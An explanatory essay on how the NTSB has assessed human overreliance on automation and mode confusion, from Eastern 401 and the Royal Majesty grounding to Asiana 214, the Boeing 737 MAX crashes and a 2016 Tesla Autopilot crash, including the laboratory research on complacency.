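# How the NTSB judges human reliance on automation, from aircraft and ships to cars

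## How the NTSB came to see monitoring as a weak point, 1972 to 1997

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, or "the Board"), established in 1967, is the independent US federal agency that investigates accidents in aviation and shipping and on railways, highways and pipelines. Its reports state a probable cause, the Board's formal account of why an accident happened, and often list contributing factors. A probable cause does not assign legal liability. The Board also issues safety recommendations, which are numbered requests to regulators, companies or other bodies. It cannot make rules itself; regulators do that, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for cars and the Coast Guard for ships. Recipients may decline a recommendation, and the Board classifies their responses. After a fatal derailment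 on the Washington subway in 1982, it sent the transit authority 37 recommendations. The NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) reports that the Board eventually closed 33 of them as acceptably answered and four as unacceptably answered.

Since the 1970s, the Board has found cases in almost every kind of vehicle where the person responsible for monitoring an automated system failed to do so adequately. Three terms recur in discussions of why this happens.

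Automation complacency means that the person supervising an automated system checks it less, usually after it has worked reliably for a long time. For example, a cook may stop looking into the oven because the timer has always rung. Overreliance on automation, the Board's usual wording in probable causes, means relying on a system to do more than it can while failing to monitor it, as when a driver keeps his eyes on the satnav and follows it into a flooded lane. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode a system is in, and so about what it is controlling. Someone who types a password without realizing that caps lock is on makes this kind of mistake.

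### Three airliners

On the night of 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, broke off their approach to Miami because the green light for the nose wheel had not come on. They climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and began working on the light. A slight push on the control wheel then disengaged the altitude hold, according to an accident table by the US research organisation MITRE, and the aircraft began to sink. A half-second chime sounded when it was 250 feet off the selected altitude, but nobody remarked on it. The aircraft hit the Everglades 94 seconds later, killing 99 people outright, and two more died later. The probable cause statement in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Eastern Air Lines, Inc. L-1011, N310EA* (1973) cites the crew's failure to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes and their distraction by the nose-wheel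 fault, but does not mention automation.

Eleven years later the wording had changed. On 28 February 1984 Scandinavian Airlines Flight 901, a DC-10, came in to New York's Kennedy airport with its autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, set to 168 knots. The calculated approach speed was 154. The aircraft touched down 4,700 feet along an 8,400-foot wet runway and ended up with its nose in a tidal basin, though everyone survived. The captain had in fact noticed: he called out that the speed was high, considered going around and let the landing continue. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Scandinavian Airlines System Flight 901 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-30* (1984) blames the crew's disregard of speed-monitoring procedures, the decision to land, and "overreliance" on an autothrottle with a history of recent faults. In the three days before the accident, crews had reported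 it holding this same aircraft 20 to 30 knots too fast. Trust earned by long good service, the usual explanation for complacency, fits that record badly. (The Board nevertheless printed, as an appendix, a paper by an airline captain called "The Automatic Complacency".)

The third case came a year later, on 19 February 1985, when China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, lost power on one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings level as the aircraft lost speed, and the crew did not notice how close the autopilot was to the limit of what it could correct. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered control. In its 1986 report, the Board again named preoccupation with a malfunction and failure to monitor the instruments, and added the captain's over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

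### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* brought these findings together. The ship left St George's, Bermuda, around noon on 9 June 1995, bound for Boston. At 22:25 the next day, with 1,509 people aboard, it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Visibility was good, the sea was calm, and all the navigation equipment was working except for one cable. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how an experienced crew sailed the ship for some 34 hours without noticing that it was off course.

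The trouble began about 52 minutes after departure, when the cable to the ship's GPS antenna separated at its connector. The cable lay exposed across the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked. The satellite signal returned briefly, then was lost permanently from about 13:11.

Raytheon, which made the receiver, had designed it to switch to dead reckoning when it lost the satellite signal. In that mode, it estimated the ship's position from the last known position, the gyrocompass heading and the speed from the ship's log, without correcting for sideways drift from wind or current. When it switched, the receiver gave a one-second series of chirps, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm, showed "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high, and marked the position data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. The receiver could also trigger a loud external alarm, but the installer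 had not connected one.

The autopilot, made by the German firm STN Atlas, did not check the invalid flag. Its designers had assumed that anything identifying itself as a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions. They expected a receiver that had lost its satellites to send blanks, stop sending or repeat the same position. Raytheon's designers had assumed that any device receiving the data would check the flag. Both assumptions were understandable, because the industry's data standard had no code for a receiver working in dead-reckoning mode, and the companies had filled the gap in incompatible ways. As a result, the autopilot kept the calculated position on the planned track while the ship drifted west. The NTSB estimated that the wind, averaging about 16 knots from the east-northeast, could have raised a current strong enough to carry the ship 8 miles in a day, not counting the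 wind's push on the tall superstructure.

The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, but it stayed silent. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position from the gyro and speed log, compared it continually with the position from the GPS receiver, and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. This is a sensible test when the receiver has real satellite data, because the two positions come from different sources. With the cable off, the receiver was sending a position calculated from the same gyro and speed log. Both positions therefore missed the same drift, and the alarm could not detect it even when it grew to 17 miles. Officers could set the limit anywhere from 10 to 990 metres, but a stricter setting would hardly have helped because the two positions were essentially identical.

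As a safeguard, the master (the ship's captain) required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. But they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, which also fed the autopilot and the electronic map, so the chart and the map agreed. The officers could have checked the GPS against Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system that uses transmitters on land. After the grounding, Loran-C showed the ship's exact position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with where the ship ran aground. The second officer said he did not normally use Loran-C to check the GPS. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

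The crew had several more chances on the last evening to notice that the ship was off course. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Sun glare kept him from confirming it by eye, and it was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from the right one. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later testified that he said this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights (radio towers on Nantucket, normally out of sight from the traffic lanes), then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. The depth alarm might have given him as much as 40 minutes' warning, but someone had left it at the harbour setting of zero.

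### What the Board made of it

The probable cause has four parts: the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues in front of him. The NTSB also listed weak international standards for training and bridge equipment as contributing factors.

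Every watch officer knew what the letters "SOL" and "DR" meant, but every one testified that he had not seen them. To explain this, the Board drew on *primary/backup inversion*, an idea that the researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had described in 1980. People come to treat a backup warning as their main source of information and stop looking at the thing it backs up. The ship had a history of short GPS dropouts, and the loud position alarm usually went off during those as well. The NTSB suggested that the officers had therefore learned to wait for the alarm and took silence to mean that all was well. It added that the GPS had worked well for about three and a half years, and that the officers "may have believed" a second source unnecessary. The Board saw the same pattern in the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines DC-9 near Detroit, whose crew had apparently relied on a warning system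 to tell them if the wings were wrongly set for take-off instead of checking the flaps themselves.

The findings on training are better supported. The second officer had learned the system on the job in three weeks, alongside his other duties, with no curriculum or exam. STN Atlas sold classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line had not bought them, and no international rule required it to. The manufacturer had already warned in its manual that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest in the job.

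The officers also could not easily have spotted the change of mode. The GPS receiver was in the chart room behind them, and the main console looked the same whether its positions came from satellites or dead reckoning. This is mode confusion as defined above, and the Board compared it to a 1992 crash near Strasbourg. The crew of an Airbus A320 had entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, on a display where the two looked nearly alike. Mode confusion became central to the Board's aviation work again with Asiana Flight 214 in 2013. The ship's autopilot could also take positions from either GPS or Loran-C but never compared them. The NTSB thought the grounding might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the two and sounded an alarm when they disagreed.

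The Board asked the Coast Guard to propose international standards that would require such comparisons. Neither agency could adopt the standards itself, and the Coast Guard could only propose them to the International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping.

Some mariners thought the Board let the crew off too lightly. *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, in the trade magazine Professional Mariner, complained that the Board had concentrated on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". That is an overstatement, because the Board included the second officer's failure to act in the probable cause and, in a separate finding, faulted both him and the chief officer for poor watchkeeping. But the criticism of the Board's emphasis is fair, since identifying a buoy by eye and believing the lookouts would have saved the ship regardless of the GPS.

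### The laboratory evidence and the quarrel over "complacency"

To explain why the officers had missed so much, the NTSB looked beyond shipping. It wrote that poor monitoring of automated equipment was not new, and in a footnote it cited its own reports on China Airlines 006, Scandinavian 901 and Eastern 401. The next footnote cited laboratory research for the claim that people are generally poor monitors of automated systems. This mattered for the Board's later work because it turned findings about three flight crews into a claim about people in general, which the Board could apply to a ship's officer and, two decades later, to drivers in the Tesla crashes.

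The main experiment behind that statement is in *The performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Participants in a simplified flight simulation used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, managed the fuel in a set of tanks, and supervised an automated system that monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Occasionally the automation missed a fault, and the participant had to catch it. For one group, the automation caught a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the other, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 82% when it varied, and the gap opened after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or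 not the reliability varied.

The Board gave that last result less attention than it deserves. The effect appeared when other work competed for people's attention, which matches Eastern 401 well, since the whole crew was absorbed in a light bulb. It matches the *Royal Majesty* less well, because the bridge was quiet on a clear evening and the manufacturer's warning was about a navigator with too little to do. The experiment supports the general claim that steady automation can dull monitoring, but it does not show that this happened on that ship.

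Other researchers objected to the word "complacency". Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, pointed out that nobody can watch every instrument all the time, and that it is rational to look less often at one that seldom fails. Even someone who samples the instruments optimally will sometimes miss a signal. A missed signal therefore doesn't show complacency unless an investigator can establish how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further and called complacency a folk model, a familiar label that passes for an explanation. If an investigator concludes that a crew was complacent because it missed something, and then explains the miss by the crew's complacency, no evidence could count against the diagnosis.

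In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) accepted the demand for a standard and included one in their definition. By that definition, a person is complacent when they are monitoring an automated system, monitor it less than some standard or optimum requires, and perform visibly worse as a result. How much the person monitored can be measured separately from the accident, for instance by tracking eye movements. In one study they reviewed, air traffic controllers who missed a conflict that the automation had failed to flag had also looked at the radar display less. They attributed complacency to how people divide their attention, and little of it to laziness. They reported that it affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

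The *Royal Majesty* case fits that definition fairly well in one respect. Good seamanship called for two independent sources of position, and the second officer's own testimony about Loran-C shows that he fell short of this standard, so the investigators did not have to infer it from the grounding. The unseen "SOL" and "DR" warnings are harder to fit. The officers read the coordinates every hour from the receiver that displayed these warnings, yet did not take them in, and "reduced checking" does not describe that well. Parasuraman and Manzey do discuss people who look without seeing, but an instruction to check more often would not obviously help such people.

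### A subway train in the snow

Five months before it adopted the *Royal Majesty* report, the Board dealt with a case in which the people monitoring the automation did notice the problem. In November 1995 managers of the Washington subway, worried about flat spots on train wheels, told controllers to let operators drive manually only in an emergency. On 6 January 1996, in snow, a train overshot Rockville station by one car. Because its front car was outside the platform's signal circuit, the train lost its assigned limit of 59 mph and defaulted to 75. The operator reported the speed by radio, and the controller told him to stay in automatic. One controller had asked several times that evening for permission to let operators switch to manual, and a supervisor had refused. The train slid through Shady Grove, the last station on the line, and hit a parked train, killing the operator.

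The NTSB found that he had acted in line with his limited experience and his instructions. It attributed the probable cause to the transit authority's management and board of directors, and wrote that "total faith in technology" was inappropriate however advanced the technology. It also found that the authority had not kept to an earlier recommendation to stop changing operating rules by word of mouth, which the NTSB had closed in 1983 as acceptably answered. The parked train was on the arrival track because managers had given only a spoken order to keep such trains off it, and staff often ignored the order.

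## Asiana 214 and the Boeing 737 MAX: mode confusion and assumptions about pilots, 2013 to 2019

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul with 307 people aboard, hit the seawall in front of its runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The weather was clear and the aircraft had no fault. The pilots thought the autothrottle was holding their speed, but it had stopped doing so when the aircraft was still more than a minute from the runway. Like the *Royal Majesty* accident, this was a case of mode confusion, but here the display showing the mode was directly in front of the crew.

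### The last minutes of Asiana 214

*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) draws on the NTSB's report to describe Asiana 214's approach. The trainee captain flying the plane had 9,684 flight hours, but only 33.5 of them were supervised flying in the 777. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a relief first officer observed from behind them. The runway's glideslope, a radio beam that guides the descent, was out of service, so the trainee had to judge his height by other means, which he had never done in a real 777.

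A controller asked the crew to hold 180 knots until they were five miles from the airport, and they let the aircraft drift too high. It passed the last checkpoint, 5.4 nautical miles out, 450 feet above the published height. At about this point the trainee followed normal practice and set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they abandoned the landing.

To come down faster, he then selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set in the selector. In this mode the autopilot holds the chosen speed by raising or lowering the nose, while the autothrottle sets the power for a climb or a descent. He expected the power to fall to idle. But the selector was set to 3,000 feet and the aircraft was already below that, so the autopilot raised the nose, the autothrottle pushed the thrust levers forward, and the aircraft began to climb.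 He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Overriding the levers put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it leaves them wherever the pilot puts them.

HOLD is harmless while the autopilot is flying in flight level change, because the autopilot then controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. Earlier in the descent, the aircraft had passed through 6,300 feet in this combination of modes. Once the trainee disconnected the autopilot, only he could control the speed, but he believed the autothrottle was doing it.

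The 777's autothrottle has an automatic engagement function, known as "wake-up", that adds power if the aircraft gets too slow, which on this approach meant about 124 knots. The trainee had seen it demonstrated in a simulator and told investigators that he was "astonished" by it. The function does not work in HOLD mode. Informa Markets points out that it would have added power if the crew had disconnected the autothrottle completely instead of leaving it connected in HOLD.

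The other feature involved the flight directors, which show steering guidance on each pilot's display. If the autopilot and both flight directors are off, the autothrottle returns to controlling speed. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off on some approaches and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. According to *Operational Factors*, the NTSB investigators' slides for the Board meeting, this crew did something similar but never had both switches off at the same moment. If they had, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots, the correct approach speed.

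At 500 feet the aircraft happened to be at its target speed of 137 knots, slightly above the correct path. Asiana required approaches to be stable by this height, but this one was not. The engines were idling at 24% of fan speed when they should have been at about 56%, and the aircraft was sinking at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing, though the NTSB cited industry figures showing that pilots continue about 97% of unstable approaches. Soon the lights beside the runway showed four reds, which meant the aircraft was far too low. The instructor said "It's low", and the trainee raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. An alert sounded at 120 knots. At 114 knots the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward, but the engines needed time to respond, and the aircraft hit the seawall about three seconds after he called for a go-around.

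### Why nobody noticed

*Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports how two NTSB investigators, William Bramble and Roger Cox, later explained the crew's behaviour at a safety conference. The instrument panel had displayed the mode change for ten seconds. The trainee did not call out that he had selected flight level change, although the airline's procedures required it, and the instructor was busy with the flaps then. Because it was a training flight, the two had also stopped keeping to their roles, with the instructor starting actions himself and the trainee deferring to him.

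After that, the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the trainee took at least 24. Bramble attributed the delays mainly to their beliefs about the automation. People look where they expect something to change, and neither man expected the speed to change. He added that people check automated functions less as their manual work increases. He called this "automation overreliance" and said that practice and training do little to remove it.

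Asiana 214 fits the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues better than the *Royal Majesty* did. The effect they found appeared only when people had other work to do, and the Asiana crew were overloaded. They were late with the flaps, had to ask for landing clearance at 600 or 700 feet, and then ran a checklist. They were also tired, since it was about 3:30 a.m. in Seoul.

The trainee also lost a cue that the aircraft was slowing down, because he had not trimmed it after disconnecting the autopilot. Pilots normally trim an aircraft so that they need no steady force on the control column, and if it then slows down, they feel the column grow heavy. The trainee was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force, so a few pounds more did not stand out. Bramble thought the trainee might have picked up the habit on the Airbus A320, which he had flown before and did not trim by hand.

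### The airline's case and the Board's answer

Before the Board's verdict, Asiana conceded that its crew had failed to watch the airspeed, but it also blamed Boeing. According to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014), the airline argued that inconsistent logic had disabled the aircraft's minimum-speed protection, and that the aircraft did not adequately warn the crew that the autothrottle had stopped maintaining speed. Asiana also said that the low-speed alert came too late to help and that the autothrottle should have kept control of the speed in HOLD mode. KQED reported that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

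The investigation found a good deal of evidence for this. The trainee thought the autothrottle was "always working", and other Asiana pilots and instructors had similar misunderstandings. The head of training at a large 777 operator told the NTSB that he didn't think crews widely knew about the exception. One ground instructor did know about it, had warned a class that included the trainee, and called it an "anomaly". Board member Robert Sumwalt, a former airline pilot, replied that Boeing had designed the aircraft that way. But FlightGlobal also reports him saying that an FAA test pilot flying the 787, which has a similar autothrottle, "did not understand this feature either". Because the misunderstanding extended to an FAA test pilot, one trainee's ignorance is a poor explanation for the error.

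The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) lists four crew errors as the probable cause and treats the automation's design only as a contributing factor. The crew mismanaged the descent, the trainee unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, and they monitored the airspeed inadequately and were late to abandon the landing. Five contributing factors help explain these errors. The first is the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately, making a mode error more likely. The others are the crew's nonstandard communication, the trainee's poor preparation for visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

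Bramble said the investigators put the four failures in chronological order so that others could learn from them. That order is reasonable, but it gives the pilots' acts more prominence than Boeing's part, even though the second cause is hard to understand without the first contributing factor. In the Board's defence, the crew could have rescued the approach without knowing anything about HOLD, because they had an airspeed indicator in front of them, idling engines at 500 feet, and four red lights.

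The probable cause for Asiana 214 does not include the word "overreliance", which the Board had used in those for Scandinavian 901 and the *Royal Majesty*. The report lists "automation reliance" as one of four reasons for the crew's poor monitoring, along with expectation, workload and fatigue. Acting chairman Christopher Hart was blunter at the Board meeting, saying that the pilots had "over-relied" on automation without fully understanding it (GBH, 2014). He added that designers trying to make up for human unreliability had unwittingly created opportunities for new kinds of error, some worse than the old ones.

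The Board issued 27 recommendations, many about rescue and firefighting. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to require better 777 training, including a demonstration of when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. Two other requests look more promising, given Bramble's view that training does little to reduce overreliance. One was for a special design review of how the 777's automation controls airspeed, to produce guidance on making such systems more intuitive for pilots. The other was for alerts that account for height and engine response time as well as speed. Boeing had designed the existing alert for cruising flight, where the danger is a stall and a crew usually has thousands of feet to recover. Near the ground, with the engines idling, a warning at the same point may come too late to act on.

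Asiana's policy had been to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the airline, the NTSB asked for more manual flying, in training and on ordinary flights. The Board thought a pilot with more practice would probably have trimmed the aircraft, noticed the speed falling and added power. It also asked Asiana to tell pilots to switch off both flight directors if they were not following them.

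### What MCAS did

At San Francisco, pilots had trusted the automation too much. Two later crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed that its designers had trusted too much in pilots to respond correctly when the automation went wrong. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

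Indonesia and Ethiopia led the 737 MAX crash investigations, and the NTSB took part because the aircraft was designed and built in the United States. The NTSB published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (ASR-19-01) in 2019, without waiting for the final reports. It covers how Boeing and the FAA had approved the design, because the FAA was still using the same process for other aircraft.

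The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. Boeing found that the engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls. Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps fully retracted, and it switched on when either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave a reading above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse it with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the high reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

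A single false reading was therefore enough to start MCAS. It also set off warnings that had no obvious connection to the tail. On both accident flights, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the left sensor read too high, by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 on the Ethiopian one. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the crew saw messages that the left and right instruments were showing different airspeeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, the nose began to drop.

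### The missing alerts

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might operate when it should not. It told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about what the pilots would do, which it applied to flight controls on all its models and which were consistent with FAA rules and guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognize an unwanted input and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without a special procedure.
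- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot would act immediately to reduce any heavy control forces, by re-trimming the aircraft or changing its configuration or flight conditions.
- The crew would follow the emergency procedures they had learned by heart.

Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. It moved the stabilizer at the same speed and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column get heavier and watched the nose go down. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading or any other cause, because it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement regardless of its cause. The pilots therefore handled a runaway stabilizer without a shaking column, messages about airspeed or altitude, or any other sign that something was wrong.

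Based on these tests and assumptions, Boeing rated the hazard "major", a level below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", meaning that it should be rare and might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. The rating depended on pilots responding promptly to an unwanted MCAS input, which could otherwise destroy the aircraft. The rating also determines how much protection the design needs. Under the current rule, as the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes it, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single fault, while a major one need only be remote. A system that one bad sensor could set off would not meet the standard for catastrophic failures. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, its pilots tested the hazard in the simulator again and the rating stayed the same.

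### What the crews did

The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight survived. They trimmed against MCAS several times before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain then used the two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor. When he switched it back on, the trouble returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

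The next day's crew trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes. The last few times, they did not fully cancel its input, and the aircraft crashed.

The Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first MCAS input. After the second, the crew talked about the cutout switches, and the flight data are consistent with the crew using them. That stopped MCAS but left the aircraft badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the data show two brief bursts of electric trim, which suggests they had turned the trim motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

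All three crews trimmed against the unwanted movement, much as Boeing had expected in its third assumption. But Boeing had also concluded that pilots would recognize continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer and go straight to the procedure with the cutout switches. MCAS instead ran intermittently, moving the stabilizer for about ten seconds, stopping when the pilot trimmed, and then starting again. Meanwhile, the control column shook and other messages indicated a problem with the instruments. None of the three crews went to the cutout switches at the first MCAS input, and each responded differently.

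The NTSB concluded that the assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. It compared the crashes with that of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a string of failure messages had hidden the underlying fault from its crew. Sumwalt, by then the Board's chairman, said that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", in remarks quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The Board had few details of how the alerts had affected each pilot's thinking, so its evidence that the test was incomplete was stronger than its evidence that the alerts had caused the delays. Its car investigations again considered how far a designer may rely on the operator, as the question of foreseeable misuse.

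### The American comments on the Ethiopian report

In December 2022 Ethiopia published its final report on Flight 302 without the NTSB's comments. The NTSB (2022), unusually, posted them on its own website. It had argued that the Ethiopian investigators paid too little attention to the crew's performance. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the Board commented that "appropriate crew management of the event", under the procedures of the time, would have let the crew recover.

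That is, strictly speaking, compatible with the Board's 2019 criticism of Boeing for assuming appropriate crew management, though it sounds like a retreat. When the NTSB released its 2019 report, it said that it "does not analyze the actions of the pilots", which it left to the countries in charge of the investigations. A crew could recover, as the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight had done, but the Board argued in 2019 that a manufacturer should not build an aircraft that depends on every crew recovering.

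There is still a difference in emphasis. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive describing the symptoms and telling pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew apparently did not do so, and investigators should ask why. But according to Aviation Week, regulators had ordered airlines to pass on written instructions, with no formal training. The claim that the right procedure would have saved the aircraft leaves open how likely a crew was to carry it out with the column shaking and the aircraft out of trim. In 2019 the Board had treated that likelihood as something Boeing should have tested.

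### The recommendations and the FAA's response

In its 2019 report, the NTSB made seven recommendations, all to the FAA. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX with every alert that might accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where needed (A-19-10). It also asked the FAA to require the same of the makers of all other American-certified airliners (A-19-11) and to warn foreign regulators (A-19-12). The FAA was to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots (A-19-13) and write them into its rules and guidance (A-19-14). It was also to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first (A-19-15), then require those systems on airliners (A-19-16). Indonesia's investigators repeated all seven recommendations in their final report a month later, according to NTSB testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee.

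The FAA responded most fully in August 2024, when it replaced its 1988 guidance on safety assessments, partly on instructions from Congress in a 2020 law. Where a design relies on the crew to respond to a failure, the manufacturer should now verify that the pilots will recognize the indications and can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. It should also consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and consider what happens if the crew does nothing or does the wrong thing. For new designs, this covers much of A-19-11 and A-19-14. If Boeing had followed this guidance on the MAX, it would have had to check whether a pilot with a shaking column would recognize a runaway stabilizer.

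The guidance leaves a lot to judgement, though. If specialists consider the indications recognizable and the workload not excessive, a manufacturer may still assume that the crew will respond correctly. Complex cases "may need" confirmation in a simulator or in flight. The FAA also says that calculating the probability of crew error is not currently feasible, so the guidance at best partly meets A-19-13's call for robust methods. Following the guidance is voluntary, and a manufacturer can propose another way to comply with the rule, so guidance alone cannot satisfy A-19-16, which asks the FAA to make the diagnostic systems compulsory.

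GAMA, the trade association for makers of general aviation aircraft, reviewed the human-factors recommendations that followed the MAX crashes and made 15 of its own, including some on pilots' response times (GAMA, 2023). In December 2024, its working group published a method for predicting crew errors, and a year later it published one for choosing test pilots who are representative of the people who will fly the aircraft (GAMA, *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*).

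## Tesla and Uber: drivers as supervisors of automation, 2016 to 2020

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across a four-lane highway into the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph with Autopilot on. Neither Autopilot nor the Tesla's driver braked. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the Tesla's driver died.

Autopilot is Tesla's name for a set of driver-assistance functions. The two relevant here are a cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they provide partial automation, or Level 2 on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, so the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and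 detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time.

### What the steering wheel can measure

The car could not check where the driver was looking. It measured torque, the turning force on the steering wheel, and the weight of a resting hand was enough to register. If the system detected no torque for long enough, it displayed "Hold Steering Wheel", then sounded a chime, then a louder one, and finally slowed the car to a stop in its lane. Above 45 mph, the first warning came after one to five minutes. At lower speeds, it came only on some curves. A driver could restart the sequence by touching the wheel.

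The Williston driver received the written warning seven times and the first chime six times. He always responded before the second chime, which met the system's standard, even though he once went nearly six minutes between warnings without the system detecting his hands on the wheel.

The Board called torque "a poor surrogate" for attention, since driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. A driver can also watch the road with his hands in his lap, so the 25-second figure does not prove that this one was looking elsewhere for the rest of the 37 minutes. His failure to react is better evidence that he was not watching. The Board calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, in clear daylight, yet the car driver neither braked nor steered. His last recorded action was to set the speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes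 before the crash.

The probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". The Board named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it had permitted the car driver to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. But a separate finding, which is hard to reconcile with the probable cause, said that investigators could not determine the reason for his inattention. The Board inferred overreliance from how he had used Autopilot over the whole trip, so its reasoning was not circular in the way Dekker and Hollnagel complained of, but it had almost no evidence other than steering-wheel torque.

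### Where the car could be used, and by whom

Tesla had written in the owner's manual that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves only by ramps. The road at Williston had side roads and driveways, and Autopilot could not reliably detect vehicles crossing from them. The car identified the type of road from GPS and map data and capped its cruising speed accordingly, but it still let the driver switch Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were clear enough.

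The Board first asked carmakers, in H-17-41, to build in safeguards that limit driving automation to the conditions it was designed for. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, which can include the type of road, the speed, the weather and the light. In H-17-42, the Board asked for better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged and to alert a driver who is not. It sent both recommendations to Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, and asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify the safeguards. The Board described the camera in Cadillac's Super Cruise, which tracks the driver's head, but did not specify that carmakers should use one.

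NHTSA had closed its investigation of the same crash in January 2017 without finding a defect. It had asked whether the systems performed as designed, and they had. No manufacturer it contacted had designed its automatic emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic. The Board asked instead whether the design made misuse too easy.

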